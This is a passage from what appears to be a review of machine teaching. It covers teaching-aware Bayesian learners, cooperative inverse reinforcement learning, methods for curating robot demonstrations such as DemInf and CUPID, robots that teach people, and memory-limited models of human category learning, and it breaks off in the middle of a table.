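A learner that knows it is being taught can reason about why the teacher chose these examples and not others. Recursive and preference-based teaching build this reasoning into a fixed convention, like the one about silence on the panel of switches. A *teaching-aware* learner instead models how the teacher chooses examples and works out how likely the teacher was to give these ones under each hypothesis. It can therefore learn from teachers who are helpful but don't always pick the best example.

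### Reasoning about the teacher's choice

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe teaching and learning with two equations. To teach a concept h, the teacher chooses the data d with probability

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α,

which favours examples that make the learner more confident in the right concept. The learner applies Bayes' rule on the assumption that the teacher chooses this way:

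P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h),

where P(h) is its belief before seeing the examples. The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. If α is 0, the teacher picks at random among the examples that are true of the concept, and if α is very large, the teacher always picks the best one. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1, so an example that makes the learner twice as confident is twice as likely to be chosen.

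Each equation depends on the other, so the calculation starts with a learner that assumes the examples are random and then alternates between the two equations. For example, a panel has two switches, at most one of which is faulty. The three hypotheses, equally likely at first, are that switch 1 is faulty, that switch 2 is faulty and that neither is. The teacher picks one switch and shows the learner whether it works.

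A *literal* learner assumes that the teacher picked the switch at random. If it sees that switch 1 works, it rules out a fault there and gives the other two hypotheses 50 percent each.

If switch 2 is faulty, showing it would make a literal learner certain of the right answer, while showing switch 1 would make it only 50 percent sure. With α = 1, the teacher therefore shows switch 2 with probability 2/3 and switch 1 with probability 1/3. If neither switch is faulty, the two examples are equally useful, so the teacher shows each with probability 1/2.

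A teaching-aware learner knows these probabilities. When it sees that switch 1 works, it gives "neither is faulty" a probability of

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 60 percent.

The learner has learned something about switch 2 from the fact that the teacher didn't show it. A second round of the same reasoning raises the figure to 64 percent, and with further rounds it approaches 67 percent. With a very large α it would be 100 percent, because a teacher who always picks the best example would never leave out a faulty switch. Recursive teaching uses that convention.

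The two equations can have several solutions, and in some of them the teacher and learner collude by using a private code. Starting from random examples avoids this because it doesn't favour any one code over another.

### Whether people reason this way

Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 students with a game in which a teacher marks points on a board as inside or outside a hidden rectangle. Students who played the teacher chose informative points. Adjusted for area, 87 percent of their inside points were in the rectangle's corners, and 97 percent of their outside points were in the band closest to the rectangle.

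Students who played the learner made matching inferences. When they believed a teacher had chosen two points inside a rectangle, they tended to draw the rectangle with those points in its corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not. As with the boxes on a grid, two corner points are then enough to teach a rectangle, which otherwise takes six points.

The model did less well when one point was inside and the other outside. Students who had first played the teacher put the inside point near a corner, as the model predicted, but those who had not did the opposite. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught may remember which examples they would use, so they don't have to work through the full chain of reasoning.

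Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found further support for the model in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*. In their study, 151 people built necklaces to teach patterns that a learner could reuse, and the necklaces were simpler than chance would produce. The model predicts this because a simple example has fewer alternative interpretations.

Another of the 2014 experiments showed how a learner can go wrong. Eighty-four people each saw three lines and judged which other lines belonged to the same category. Some saw lines picked at random from the category, and others saw lines that earlier participants had chosen to teach it. The experimenters told some people in each group the truth about where the lines came from and misled the rest.

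People who believed a teacher had chosen the lines generalised more narrowly. Those who saw random lines but believed a teacher had chosen them generalised most narrowly. Teachers often chose a short, a medium and a long line to show the full range, whereas random lines tend to be closer together. People who thought the random lines came from a teacher seem to have mistaken the small range of those lines for the range of the whole category. The model predicts this error, which comes entirely from their false belief about the teacher.

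### Doing a task and showing it

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) applies the same model to demonstrations. The teacher's data are a route through a grid, and the hypotheses are reward functions. Someone who is only doing the task takes a route with a high reward, while someone who is showing it prefers a route that would lead an observer to infer the right reward function.

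In their first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the other, the showing group, earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after watching them. People could reach one of the goals by going up and then right, or right and then up. The second route starts toward a different goal in the lower right corner, so the first is clearer. The showing group took the clearer route to a goal more often, an average of 1.82 times per goal compared with 1.05. They also swerved more on the way to the lower right goal, which the model had not predicted.

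In the second experiment, orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe. The 58 participants knew which colours were safe, and those in the showing group also earned points based on a learner's later score on a different grid.

People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it went out of their way to step on several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and walked in loops across the boundaries between safe colours. On average, they revisited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the other group.

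Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that a demonstrator is only doing the task. The algorithm estimated the rewards more accurately from the showing routes, so a learner can benefit from good teaching without knowing that it is being taught.

However, participants in this experiment lost no points for extra steps on safe tiles, and the two groups earned about the same for their own routes. People may give less informative demonstrations when a detour takes significant time or effort.

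### An IRL learner that expects good demonstrations

Brown and Niekum, whose SCOT algorithm chooses demonstrations for IRL learners, also designed a learner that expects such demonstrations. Standard Bayesian IRL scores each candidate reward R by how well the demonstrated actions fit it. *Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL* (BIO-IRL) also asks whether a good teacher with that reward would have chosen these demonstrations. It gives a set of demonstrations D the likelihood

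P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ · gap(D, R)) · ∏ P(a | s, R),

where the product covers every demonstrated action a and the state s in which the teacher took it.

To compute the gap, the learner runs SCOT as if R were the true reward and keeps as many of SCOT's demonstrations as the teacher gave. It then scores both sets by how closely their inequalities match those that define the behavioural equivalence class for R. The gap is the difference between the two scores. λ is the learner's confidence that the demonstrations are informative, and when it is 0 the method is ordinary Bayesian IRL. A gap of 0.2 multiplies the likelihood by 0.82 if λ is 1 and by 0.14 if λ is 10.

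Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a Markov chain, a row of orange, white and black states with two actions in each. The teacher gives a single demonstration that is consistent with several policies. Bayesian IRL gives the same likelihood to every reward that leads to one of those policies.

BIO-IRL favours rewards in which orange and black are equally good and both are better than white. If the teacher had preferred black to both other colours, the most informative demonstration would have started in the leftmost state and gone to the rightmost. The teacher gave a different demonstration, which is evidence against that preference even though the demonstrated actions are consistent with it.

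In a simulated task where balls on a table have to go into one of four bins, BIO-IRL learned from fewer demonstrations than Bayesian IRL across 50 random rewards. SCOT chose all the demonstrations, so the teacher behaved exactly as BIO-IRL assumes. The result shows how much the assumption can help when it is true, but not how well the method would work with a human teacher.

### Why the best action can be a lesson

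*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that teaching can also arise without being a goal in itself. It describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot has to infer it from what the person does, so the person's actions matter both for what they achieve directly and for what the robot learns from them.

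In one of their examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and only the person knows θ. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples concludes that the person prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each lowers the value of the person's own work by 0.02 but raises the total from 46.92 to 51.

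The person does best to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55), even if the robot assumes that the person is maximising the immediate reward. Working alone, the person would have no reason to make one of each unless θ was exactly 0.5. In this game the robot would make the same choices if it knew that it was being taught, so the whole gain comes from the person's change of behaviour.

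Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when a simulated person steered a robot around a grid. A demonstrator who was only doing the task went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. An instructive demonstrator also visited other rewarding areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot estimated the reward more accurately and behaved better afterwards when it learned from instructive demonstrations.

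The robot learned best when it assumed the person was fairly good at the task but not perfect. It learned nothing if it assumed random behaviour. If it assumed perfect behaviour, many different rewards predicted the same route, so the person's demonstrations could not distinguish between them.

Computing the best pair of strategies takes a lot of computation because the robot has to consider what the person would do under every possible reward. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation exponentially and solved larger games. In the solutions, the person teaches, the robot interprets the person's actions as teaching, and the person gets a higher reward. But these strategies assume that the two sides can coordinate perfectly beforehand, and a robot usually can't be sure that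 a real person will follow the agreed strategy.

### When the person is not teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when a robot is wrong about whether it is being taught. A *literal* person just does the task, and a *literal* robot assumes the person is doing only that. A *pedagogic* person tries to teach a literal robot, and a *pedagogic* robot assumes the person is doing so.

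In one example, a robot has to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If it isn't, both people take the pavement.

Suppose the robot is undecided about whether the grass is allowed, and then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot puts the chance that the grass is allowed at one in three, and a pedagogic robot puts it at zero. If the person is literal, the pedagogic robot becomes certain on weak evidence, and it will be wrong half the time when the grass is allowed. If the person is pedagogic and the robot is literal, the robot is merely less sure than it could be.

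Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any game where the two sides share a payoff. Let U(H, R) be the payoff for a person H and a robot R, with 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The two outer inequalities hold because a pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, and a literal robot for a literal person. The middle one follows from an assumption that a person who tries to teach a literal robot does at least as well as one who doesn't.

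A literal robot therefore has the better worst case. But this doesn't settle which robot to build, because the theorem doesn't compare what a pedagogic robot gains when it is right with what it loses when it is wrong. If a pedagogic robot's payoff were 100 with people who teach and 50 with people who don't, and a literal robot's were 60 and 55, the pedagogic robot would gain 40 in the first case and lose only 5 in the second. It would be the better choice unless teaching was rare.

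The stronger evidence against pedagogic robots comes from real people. Milli and Dragan used the routes from the coloured-tile experiment and checked how often each robot picked the right one of the eight reward functions. As the theorem predicts, a pedagogic robot paired with people who were only doing the task was significantly less accurate than a literal robot paired with people who were showing it. Even with people who were showing the task, the pedagogic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though not significantly. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better.

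One explanation is that people asked to teach don't always do so. The literal model better described 89.7 percent of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70 percent of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the pedagogic robot still did better than the literal one in the simulation. Real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

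Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people did not make it better at inferring the reward. The new model, a mixture of the other two, predicted people's actions much better than either alone.

Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that a model that predicts people's behaviour better can lead a robot to worse inferences. There are two possible rewards, A and B. Under A, people go left twice and take the middle route once. Under B, they take the middle route twice and go right four times. A model with exactly these frequencies gives the middle route a probability of 1/3 under both rewards, so a robot that sees someone take it learns nothing about the reward. A second model swaps the frequencies under B, making the middle route twice as common as the right one. It predicts behaviour less well, but it leads a robot that sees someone take the middle route to favour B by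 two to one, and B was the true reward in two of the three cases where people took that route.

The example depends on a robot that treats A and B as equally likely when B was twice as common. With the right starting beliefs, the accurate model would have led to the same conclusion. But there are other reasons a model might predict people's behavior better without being better at inferring what they want. For instance, it might capture how often people retrace their steps, which may be weak evidence of what they want.

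This evidence comes from one small experiment with simple grids, and the people in the showing group also earned points for their own routes, which gave them a reason not to teach all the time. Still, it shows that a robot can't safely assume people are teaching just because they were asked to. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of building stronger assumptions about people into them.

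Later work has found benefits when the teacher and learner are both artificial. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained simulated robot arms to arrange three blocks. Suppose the green and red blocks are next to each other, and the goal is to have the blue block close to the green one. Moving the blue block over would put it close to both, so a pedagogical teacher moves the green block to the blue one instead. The teacher learns to do this because it receives an extra reward whenever it can infer its goal from its own movements.

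The learner receives the same kind of extra reward, which encourages it to act differently for different goals. It then uses its own policy to interpret the teacher's demonstrations. A teacher and learner with these rewards learned faster than a pair without them, especially when there were few demonstrations.

This doesn't answer the objection, since the experiments had no human teachers. The learner is also less vulnerable to the problem than a pedagogic robot. It interprets a demonstration by working out which goal would have led it to act the same way, without assuming that the teacher chose the demonstration to be informative. The teacher then tells it whether its guess was right.

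The same concern applies to learners that adjust their parameters after each example. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* describes a 2021 method, iterative teacher-aware learning, that compares the example the teacher chose with labelled alternatives the teacher could have chosen. According to the review, the benefit can disappear if the teacher doesn't choose examples as the method assumes. The method also needs labels for the alternatives, which are usually missing when a person marks only a few errors in an image.

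### Learners that report what they have understood

A teacher can be wrong about the learner too, especially when several people teach it. Mirenzi and Admoni give the example of a household robot learning to set the table. One family member teaches it where the cutlery goes, and another later shows it where to put the mug. When the first returns, they don't know about the second lesson and waste time teaching the mug's position again.

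*Teacher-model drift* is the difference between what the learner believes and what the teacher thinks it believes. In the simulations described at the start, where four teachers took turns, drift reduced the learner's advantage from being taught. Mirenzi and Admoni address this by having the learner make *understanding statements*. In each one, the learner ranks two options, as the teacher does in its lessons, to show that it already knows which is better.

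They compared two ways for the learner to choose a statement. A *mean* statement summarises the learner's average belief, whatever the teacher knows. A *ToM-2* (second-order theory of mind) statement depends on what the learner thinks the teacher believes about the learner's beliefs. From all the statements consistent with its own beliefs, the learner picks the one that would most correct the teacher's view of them. In the table-setting example, it would say that it already knows the mug goes behind the plate. The learner is acting as a machine teacher here, and its target is the teacher's knowledge of the learner.

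In a worked example with two features, one teacher misses a lesson that ruled out three quarters of the remaining rewards, which amounts to two bits of information. The tailored statement restores both bits, while the mean statement restores 0.68 bits. In the simulations with four teachers, tailored statements also recovered more of the lost advantage.

The results with people were more mixed. In a study with 101 participants, each person took turns teaching with a simulated co-teacher. The learner's final beliefs were closer to the true reward with tailored statements than with mean statements or none. When the researchers measured only the improvement from the participants' own lessons, tailored statements beat no statements but not mean statements. Some of the overall advantage over mean statements may therefore have come from the simulated co-teacher, which takes in every statement perfectly.

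To choose a tailored statement, the learner has to track what the teacher thinks the learner knows. It does this by assuming that the teacher draws the same conclusions from each lesson as the learner does and fully absorbs every statement. If a human teacher forgets or misreads a statement, the learner may correct a misunderstanding the teacher doesn't have and leave the real one in place.

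## Teaching robots, and robots that teach

People who demonstrate a task to a robot usually know what they want it to do but not how it learns. A teaching algorithm can help if someone can turn its logic into advice people can follow.

### Advice for human teachers

Cakmak and Lopes, whose algorithm chooses demonstrations by volume minimisation, also tested whether its logic could help people teach. They recruited participants online to teach a robot to cross terrain on a foreign planet. Each person taught one of four tasks, with or without guidance. In one task the robot had to reach a star, and crossing a dark square used ten times as much battery as crossing a light one. In another it could go to either of two treasures, one worth twice as much as the other.

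When a participant clicked a square, the software drew the best route from there, so the participant only had to choose where each demonstration started. As in the six-cell grid, a robot learns more from some starting points than from others. Suppose the direct route crosses one dark square, and the way around it crosses k light squares. A robot that sees the detour learns that the penalty for a dark square is at least k times that for a light one. With k = 2 this bound is weak, but with k = 9 it is close to the true ratio of ten. The best starting points are therefore those where the two routes are almost equally good.

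In simulations of the two tasks with a single goal, a robot needed about 16 times as many demonstrations when they started in random places as when the algorithm chose them. With two goals, it needed about eight times as many. The guidance for human teachers explained the idea behind the algorithm, which is to show the robot choosing between real alternatives. People who received this guidance gave more informative demonstrations than people who taught in their own way.

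Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, tried two kinds of guidance for teaching categories to a virtual agent. One was a step-by-step recipe for concepts that require several features at once. Suppose objects have six yes-or-no features and the target is "red and round". The teacher first shows two red, round objects that differ in all four other features, which proves that none of those four matters. The teacher then shows two objects that each differ from a positive example in only one feature, one round but not red and the other red but not round, which proves that both features are necessary. These four examples are enough. In general, a concept with r relevant features takes r + 2 examples, or r + 1 if every feature is relevant.

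The other kind of guidance was a rule of thumb to pick borderline examples, the ones most similar to something in the opposite category. This suits a learner that gives each new object the label of the most similar example it has seen. It also goes against how people usually teach, since everyone who taught Khan and colleagues' robot about graspable objects started with examples far from the boundary.

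Cakmak and Thomaz ran four experiments in three domains. People often didn't find the best sequence of examples on their own, but guidance substantially improved their teaching. The experimenters replaced participants who gave no comprehensible answers to open-ended questions, so the results probably describe people who take instructions fairly seriously.

Both studies made the job easier than it is with a real robot. The experimenters explained the target to the teacher, and in the navigation tasks nobody could give a clumsy demonstration. With motor skills, the quality of the movement matters too. *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (Aoyama, 2021) used machine teaching to derive a score for demonstration quality, then used the score to guide and train novices. This cut the error in the learned skill by up to 66.5 percent, but that was the best case, with a simple learner,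 so the usual gain on a more complicated robot could be much smaller.

### When a robot only seems to learn

People also adapt their teaching to what the robot appears to have learned. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 papers and compared when each robot actually learned with when its teacher would have thought it did. In some experiments, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and responses made it seem to be learning. Teachers exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing to help it, but this did not change what the robot did later.

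In other experiments the robot learned only after the teacher had finished, so the teacher could not tell which demonstrations had been useful and tended to repeat safe, similar ones. One study compared this with a robot that learned during the teaching and asked for particular demonstrations. People who did all their teaching first gave more redundant examples, took longer and reported a higher mental workload.

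A false impression of learning can also improve the data. In another of the studies, the robot moved to a new position between demonstrations for some participants and stayed put for others. In both cases it learned only after the demonstrations, but people who taught the moving robot cared more about giving varied examples, their data was more varied, and their robot performed better. Anyone collecting demonstrations could probably get much of this benefit by changing the starting position, without suggesting that the robot is learning.

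Dallas and colleagues took all 20 papers from one reference list, and the studies differed in their tasks, their algorithms and when the robot learned. Comparisons within a single study are therefore better evidence than patterns across studies.

### Scoring demonstrations after collection

Many robot policies now learn by *behaviour cloning*, which means training a network to reproduce the demonstrator's actions. The largest pooled datasets hold about a million demonstrations, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026). Training weights them all equally, so a smaller, consistent set often works better than a larger one that mixes different operators' strategies. An engineer can score the demonstrations after collection and train on the best, instead of improving the teachers.

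One way to score them needs nothing but the data. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, call their method DemInf. It measures how much the robot's state S reveals about the demonstrator's action A:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S).

H(A) is the entropy, or variety, of the actions overall, and H(A | S) is the variety that remains once the state is known. Suppose an operator steers a robot left half the time and right half the time. If the state always determines the direction, the score is 1 bit. If the operator makes a mistake one time in ten, the score falls to about 0.53 bits. An operator who always steers left is perfectly predictable but scores zero, because the actions don't depend on the state.

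Nobody can calculate these entropies directly for images and continuous movements, so DemInf first compresses each state and each action into a few numbers. For every state-action pair, it finds the distance to the nearest other pairs, then counts how many other states and how many other actions lie within that distance. Lower counts give a higher score. If many similar states led to quite different actions, the state count is high and the score is low.

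The method averages these scores over each demonstration and discards the demonstrations with the lowest averages. It doesn't discard individual moments, because the moment when the gripper should close is hard to predict but essential to the task.

When a simulated robot learned from camera images to move a can, filtering its training data with DemInf improved performance by more than 10 percent over using all the data. Hejna and colleagues also tried two tasks on a real robot, and in both, training on the half of the data that DemInf selected worked better than training on a random half. In the harder task, putting a pen in a cup, training on all 60 demonstrations worked slightly better than training on DemInf's half, even though half of the 60 contained deliberate mistakes.

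### Tracing success and failure to demonstrations

A predictable demonstration can still teach a robot the wrong thing. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) scores demonstrations by their effect on whether the robot succeeds. Measuring this effect exactly would require retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn. CUPID avoids that with *influence functions*, which use gradients to estimate how the trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight.

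The robot first trains on all the data and then attempts the task, 100 times in simulation or 25 times in the real world. Each attempt τ counts as R(τ) = 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. Leaving aside a correction for length, the score of a demonstration ξ is

score(ξ) = average over τ of R(τ) · Σ influence of (s, a) on (s′, a′),

where the sum covers every state-action pair (s, a) in the demonstration and every pair (s′, a′) in the attempt. The influence is positive if training more on (s, a) would make the robot more likely to do a′ in s′. A demonstration therefore gains points for encouraging the actions that led to success and loses points for encouraging those that led to failure.

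In one experiment, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf, either by sliding it or by picking it up and placing it. Twice as many demonstrations showed sliding as showed picking and placing. Agia and colleagues then changed how the weight was distributed in the bin so that sliding no longer worked reliably. The original policy always slid the bin and never succeeded. A policy trained on demonstrations selected with CUPID picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of attempts. Selecting with DemInf didn't help, because it scored the pick-and-place demonstrations lower for being more varied.

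In another experiment, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, in a direction that depended on whether another book lay on top. Each direction was more common with one background colour, and the robot had partly learned to follow the colour. CUPID raised the robot's successes from 11 to 21 out of 25 attempts. In both experiments, CUPID had an advantage over DemInf because only CUPID used the robot's failures under the test conditions.

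Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, replace the robot's attempts with a small set of good demonstrations that they keep out of training. They compare the gradient of each training pair with the gradients of the pairs in this set, and score the training pair by its closest match. They use the closest match rather than the average because a good example of reaching, for instance, gives little information about how to grasp. Each training demonstration's score is the average of its pairs' scores.

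A robot trained on the selected data grasped a banana in 86.7 percent of attempts, compared with 56.7 percent for the best rival method. However, 40 of the 100 original demonstrations were failed grasps, and removing failures is easier than choosing among successes. A second test used training data with no failures, in which the objects were a peach, a mango, a snack and gum. After training on the highest-scoring half of this data, the robot grasped a banana in 93.3 percent of attempts, far more than after training on all of it.

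### Does selection beat using everything?

The most careful comparison so far is less encouraging. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, tested several methods, including their own version of CUPID, on simulated tasks. In one of them, the robot had to put a square nut on a peg. It learned from 300 successful demonstrations by six operators of varying skill. When it trained on all of them, it succeeded 79.7 percent of the time. With selected subsets, its success rates in percent were:

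| Selection | 75 demonstrations | 150 demonstrations | 225 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.5 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| Shortest | 63.0 | 76.5 | 80.4 |
| CUPID | 62.8 | 77.2 | 82.0 |
| Most diverse routes | 41.7 | 68.5 | 77.0 |

No selected set was significantly better than the full data, here or in the other main comparisons. The shortest 150 demonstrations did significantly better than a random 150, but CUPID's lead over random selection was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A useful gain over the full data is still possible, since the 95 percent confidence interval for CUPID's best result runs from 1.5 percentage points below the full data to 6.1 above it.

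Choosing demonstrations for diversity did the most harm, because unusual routes were often bad ones. Of the 75 demonstrations with the most diverse routes, 51 came from the less skilled operators and only two from the most skilled.

Xu and colleagues also found that an existing measure of smoothness was really a measure of length. It adds up the energy of the robot's positions over all frequencies, which by a standard identity equals

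T · Σ ‖x(t)‖²,

where T is the number of time steps and x(t) is the position at step t. This total stays the same if one shuffles the positions, so it can't distinguish a smooth movement from a jerky one. On the nut task it ranked the demonstrations almost exactly by length.

How success was measured mattered as much as the method. At first, Xu and colleagues saved the policy at several points in training, tested each version 50 times and reported the best result. By this measure, keeping the shortest 225 demonstrations raised success from 76.7 to 86.7 percent. When they tested only the final version, 200 times and with a different random seed, the same selection lowered success from 80.5 to 79.5 percent. Reporting the best result may have favored versions that got lucky in testing, as with the curriculum schedules, although the experiment can't separate that effect from those of the extra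 tests and the new seed.

These results are compatible with CUPID's large gains on real robots. Agia and colleagues also found that on the nut task, removing almost any demonstration made the robot worse. Their large gains with the bin and the book came when the data had a definite flaw, such as too many examples of a strategy that no longer worked. Hejna and colleagues reported their clearest gain on the can task. Xu and colleagues' policy for that task used state information instead of images and already succeeded 96.7 percent of the time with all the data, so selecting data could not improve it much.

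### Selection without a known target

A machine teacher that is given the target can compute when a lesson is complete, as SCOT does, but an engineer selecting robot data has no target to check against. CUPID uses successes and failures instead, Lee and colleagues' method uses a few good demonstrations, and DemInf uses neither.

The engineer also can't select an example that nobody recorded. If every demonstration with the recycling bin had shown sliding, no subset could have taught the robot to pick the bin up. CUPID also scores each demonstration separately, so two nearly identical ones can both rank highly even if the second adds nothing, whereas a set cover teacher would skip the second. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring interactions between demonstrations can reduce the gains when the selected set is large.

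As in the ridge regression example, the best lesson depends on the learner. *DATAFARM* (2026) describes a pretrained robot policy that succeeded in 1.7 percent of attempts at three new tasks. Fine-tuning it on successful demonstrations generated by a planning program raised the success rate only to 8.3 percent. Fine-tuning on planner demonstrations aligned with the pretrained policy raised it to 56.7 percent.

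### Robots that teach people to predict them

A robot can also be the teacher. Someone who works next to a robot needs to predict what it will do, and the robot can help by showing well-chosen examples of its behaviour. The target is the robot's own reward function, which is known exactly, but the person watching is hard to model.

Huang and colleagues chose examples for a viewer who reasons roughly like a Bayesian IRL learner with a fixed list of candidate rewards. The true reward has to be on that list, and a longer list takes more computation. Starting in 2021, Michael Lee, Henny Admoni and Reid Simmons instead adapted SCOT to human viewers. Narayan's *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025) describes and extends their later system.

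The system represents the viewer's beliefs as a set of guesses about the reward weights. Each demonstration gives an inequality, as it would for an IRL learner. All guesses that satisfy the inequality count equally, and the others count for less the further they are from satisfying it. This rule is less strict than the one SCOT assumes for its ideal learner, because a person may miss the point of a demonstration. The system then looks for demonstrations in which the robot's route differs from the one the viewer probably expects.

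After a few demonstrations, the viewer predicts the robot's route in a new grid. The system uses the answer to correct its estimate of what the viewer believes. If the answer is wrong, the viewer sees the correct route next to their own. Narayan, Lee, Admoni and Simmons found that people predicted the robot's actions better when lessons went from simple to hard and when they got feedback on their answers, but they still had trouble with complicated policies.

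Narayan tested whether it helps to show people mistakes, as some mathematics teachers do. Participants learned about two robots in small grid worlds. One was a taxi that delivered a package. It lost one point for every action and extra points for mud, and earned a reward at recharging stations. The other could save energy by riding a skateboard. Narayan disguised features such as mud as coloured shapes, so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew.

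Everyone saw the same demonstrations and answered practice questions about the same grids. The 14 people in the control group predicted the robot's route. Another 13 predicted it and explained their reasoning. The remaining 12 saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it and then gave the right one. The wrong routes were based on mistakes people often made in an earlier study, such as cutting through mud because they thought it carried a smaller penalty than two extra steps.

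Participants took a test immediately afterwards and another 24 to 36 hours later. Narayan measured how many routes they predicted correctly, how much reward their wrong answers would have lost, how much they felt they had learned and how taxing they found it. The results supported none of the six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly on either test (p = 0.53 and p = 0.87 for correct routes) or in how much their scores changed between the two.

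The abstract nevertheless suggests that the new exercises improved retention. On average, both groups that wrote explanations got more routes right on the second test than on the first, while the control group got fewer. But differences this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.59). Only 30 of the 39 people returned for the second test, including eight of the 13 who had explained only their own reasoning, so the averages may also reflect who came back. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

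The written explanations offer some support for treating viewers as IRL learners. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and costs, and they generally predicted the robot's behavior better than the rest. Only two mainly copied earlier demonstrations. The groups were small, so the difference in performance is weak evidence, and asking people for reasons may have encouraged them to think about costs.

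### Checking a lesson

Repetition is the easiest fault to find. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* reports that extra demonstrations of the same scene and object stop helping after about fifty, while more variety in scenes, objects and tasks continues to help. Counting distinct situations as well as demonstrations is therefore useful. When filtering with DemInf, it also helps to watch some of the highest-scoring demonstrations, because a robot that stands still is very predictable, so a long pause can raise a score without teaching anything.

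A robot can fail completely in a situation that nobody has tested, as in the recycling bin example. Before relying on a policy, one can change things that stayed constant in the demonstrations, such as an object's weight or the colour of the background, and see whether the robot still succeeds. Similarly, one can test a learned reward in a new environment, such as one with a much longer detour around the mud.

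When the robot is the teacher, the most likely fault is that its model of the viewer is wrong. One can check this by asking people to predict the robot's route in new grids and comparing their mistakes with those the model predicts. If the model implies that most viewers now know the robot avoids mud, but their predicted routes still cross it, further demonstrations chosen with the same model may again fail to address the misunderstanding. Asking people whether they understand is not enough, because in Narayan's pilot tests people often rated a question as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed.

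## Teaching people

A teacher can read a program's learning rule in its code but has to guess how a person learns. Researchers in machine teaching usually take a mathematical model of learning from psychology, fit it to data about real people, and compute the lesson that the model learns best from. The lesson should work for people to the extent that they learn as the model does.

### Categories and limited memory

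Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, taught people to sort lines into two categories, which we can call short and long. The best boundary is at 0.5 on a length scale from 0 to 1, but lines near it can belong to either category, so even a perfect learner gets 21.6 percent of the test lines wrong.

In their model, a person classifies a new line x by recalling earlier examples, one at a time. Similar examples come to mind more easily, so example i has the weight

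e^(−c·|x − xᵢ|).

The person answers once one category is γ recollections ahead of the other. If S₁ is the total weight of the long examples and S₀ that of the short ones, the probability of answering "long" is

(b + S₁)^γ / [(b + S₁)^γ + (b + S₀)^γ],

where b stands for irrelevant memories. With a small γ, a few unlucky recollections can decide the answer. Data from an earlier experiment gave b = 5.07, c = 2.96 and γ = 4.8. For comparison, Patil and colleagues also computed lessons for a learner with practically unlimited memory, whose γ was ten times as large.

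Suppose a lesson has ten short lines at 0.435 and ten long ones at 0.565, and the learner then sees a line at 0.75, which is clearly long. The weights are 5.8 for long and 3.9 for short, so the learner with limited memory answers "long" only 71 percent of the time. If the examples are at 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the weights are 8.6 and 2.0, and the learner answers "long" 96 percent of the time. The examples at 0.435 and 0.565 do slightly better for a line at 0.55, with 71 percent against 65, but a line there is almost as likely to be short as long, so the learner has little to gain.

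The best 20-example lesson for a learner with limited memory therefore has two tight clumps far from the boundary. A random sample of the test lines would instead include many ambiguous ones, about a fifth of them with labels that contradict the boundary. The two-point lesson for a threshold also differs, because its examples are close to the boundary, although people who teach a threshold tend to start with clear cases too.

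With unlimited memory, only the innermost pair of examples matters. Any lesson that places this pair symmetrically around the boundary is optimal, including one with clumps close to it. The two models predict these error rates, in percent:

| Lesson | Limited memory | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
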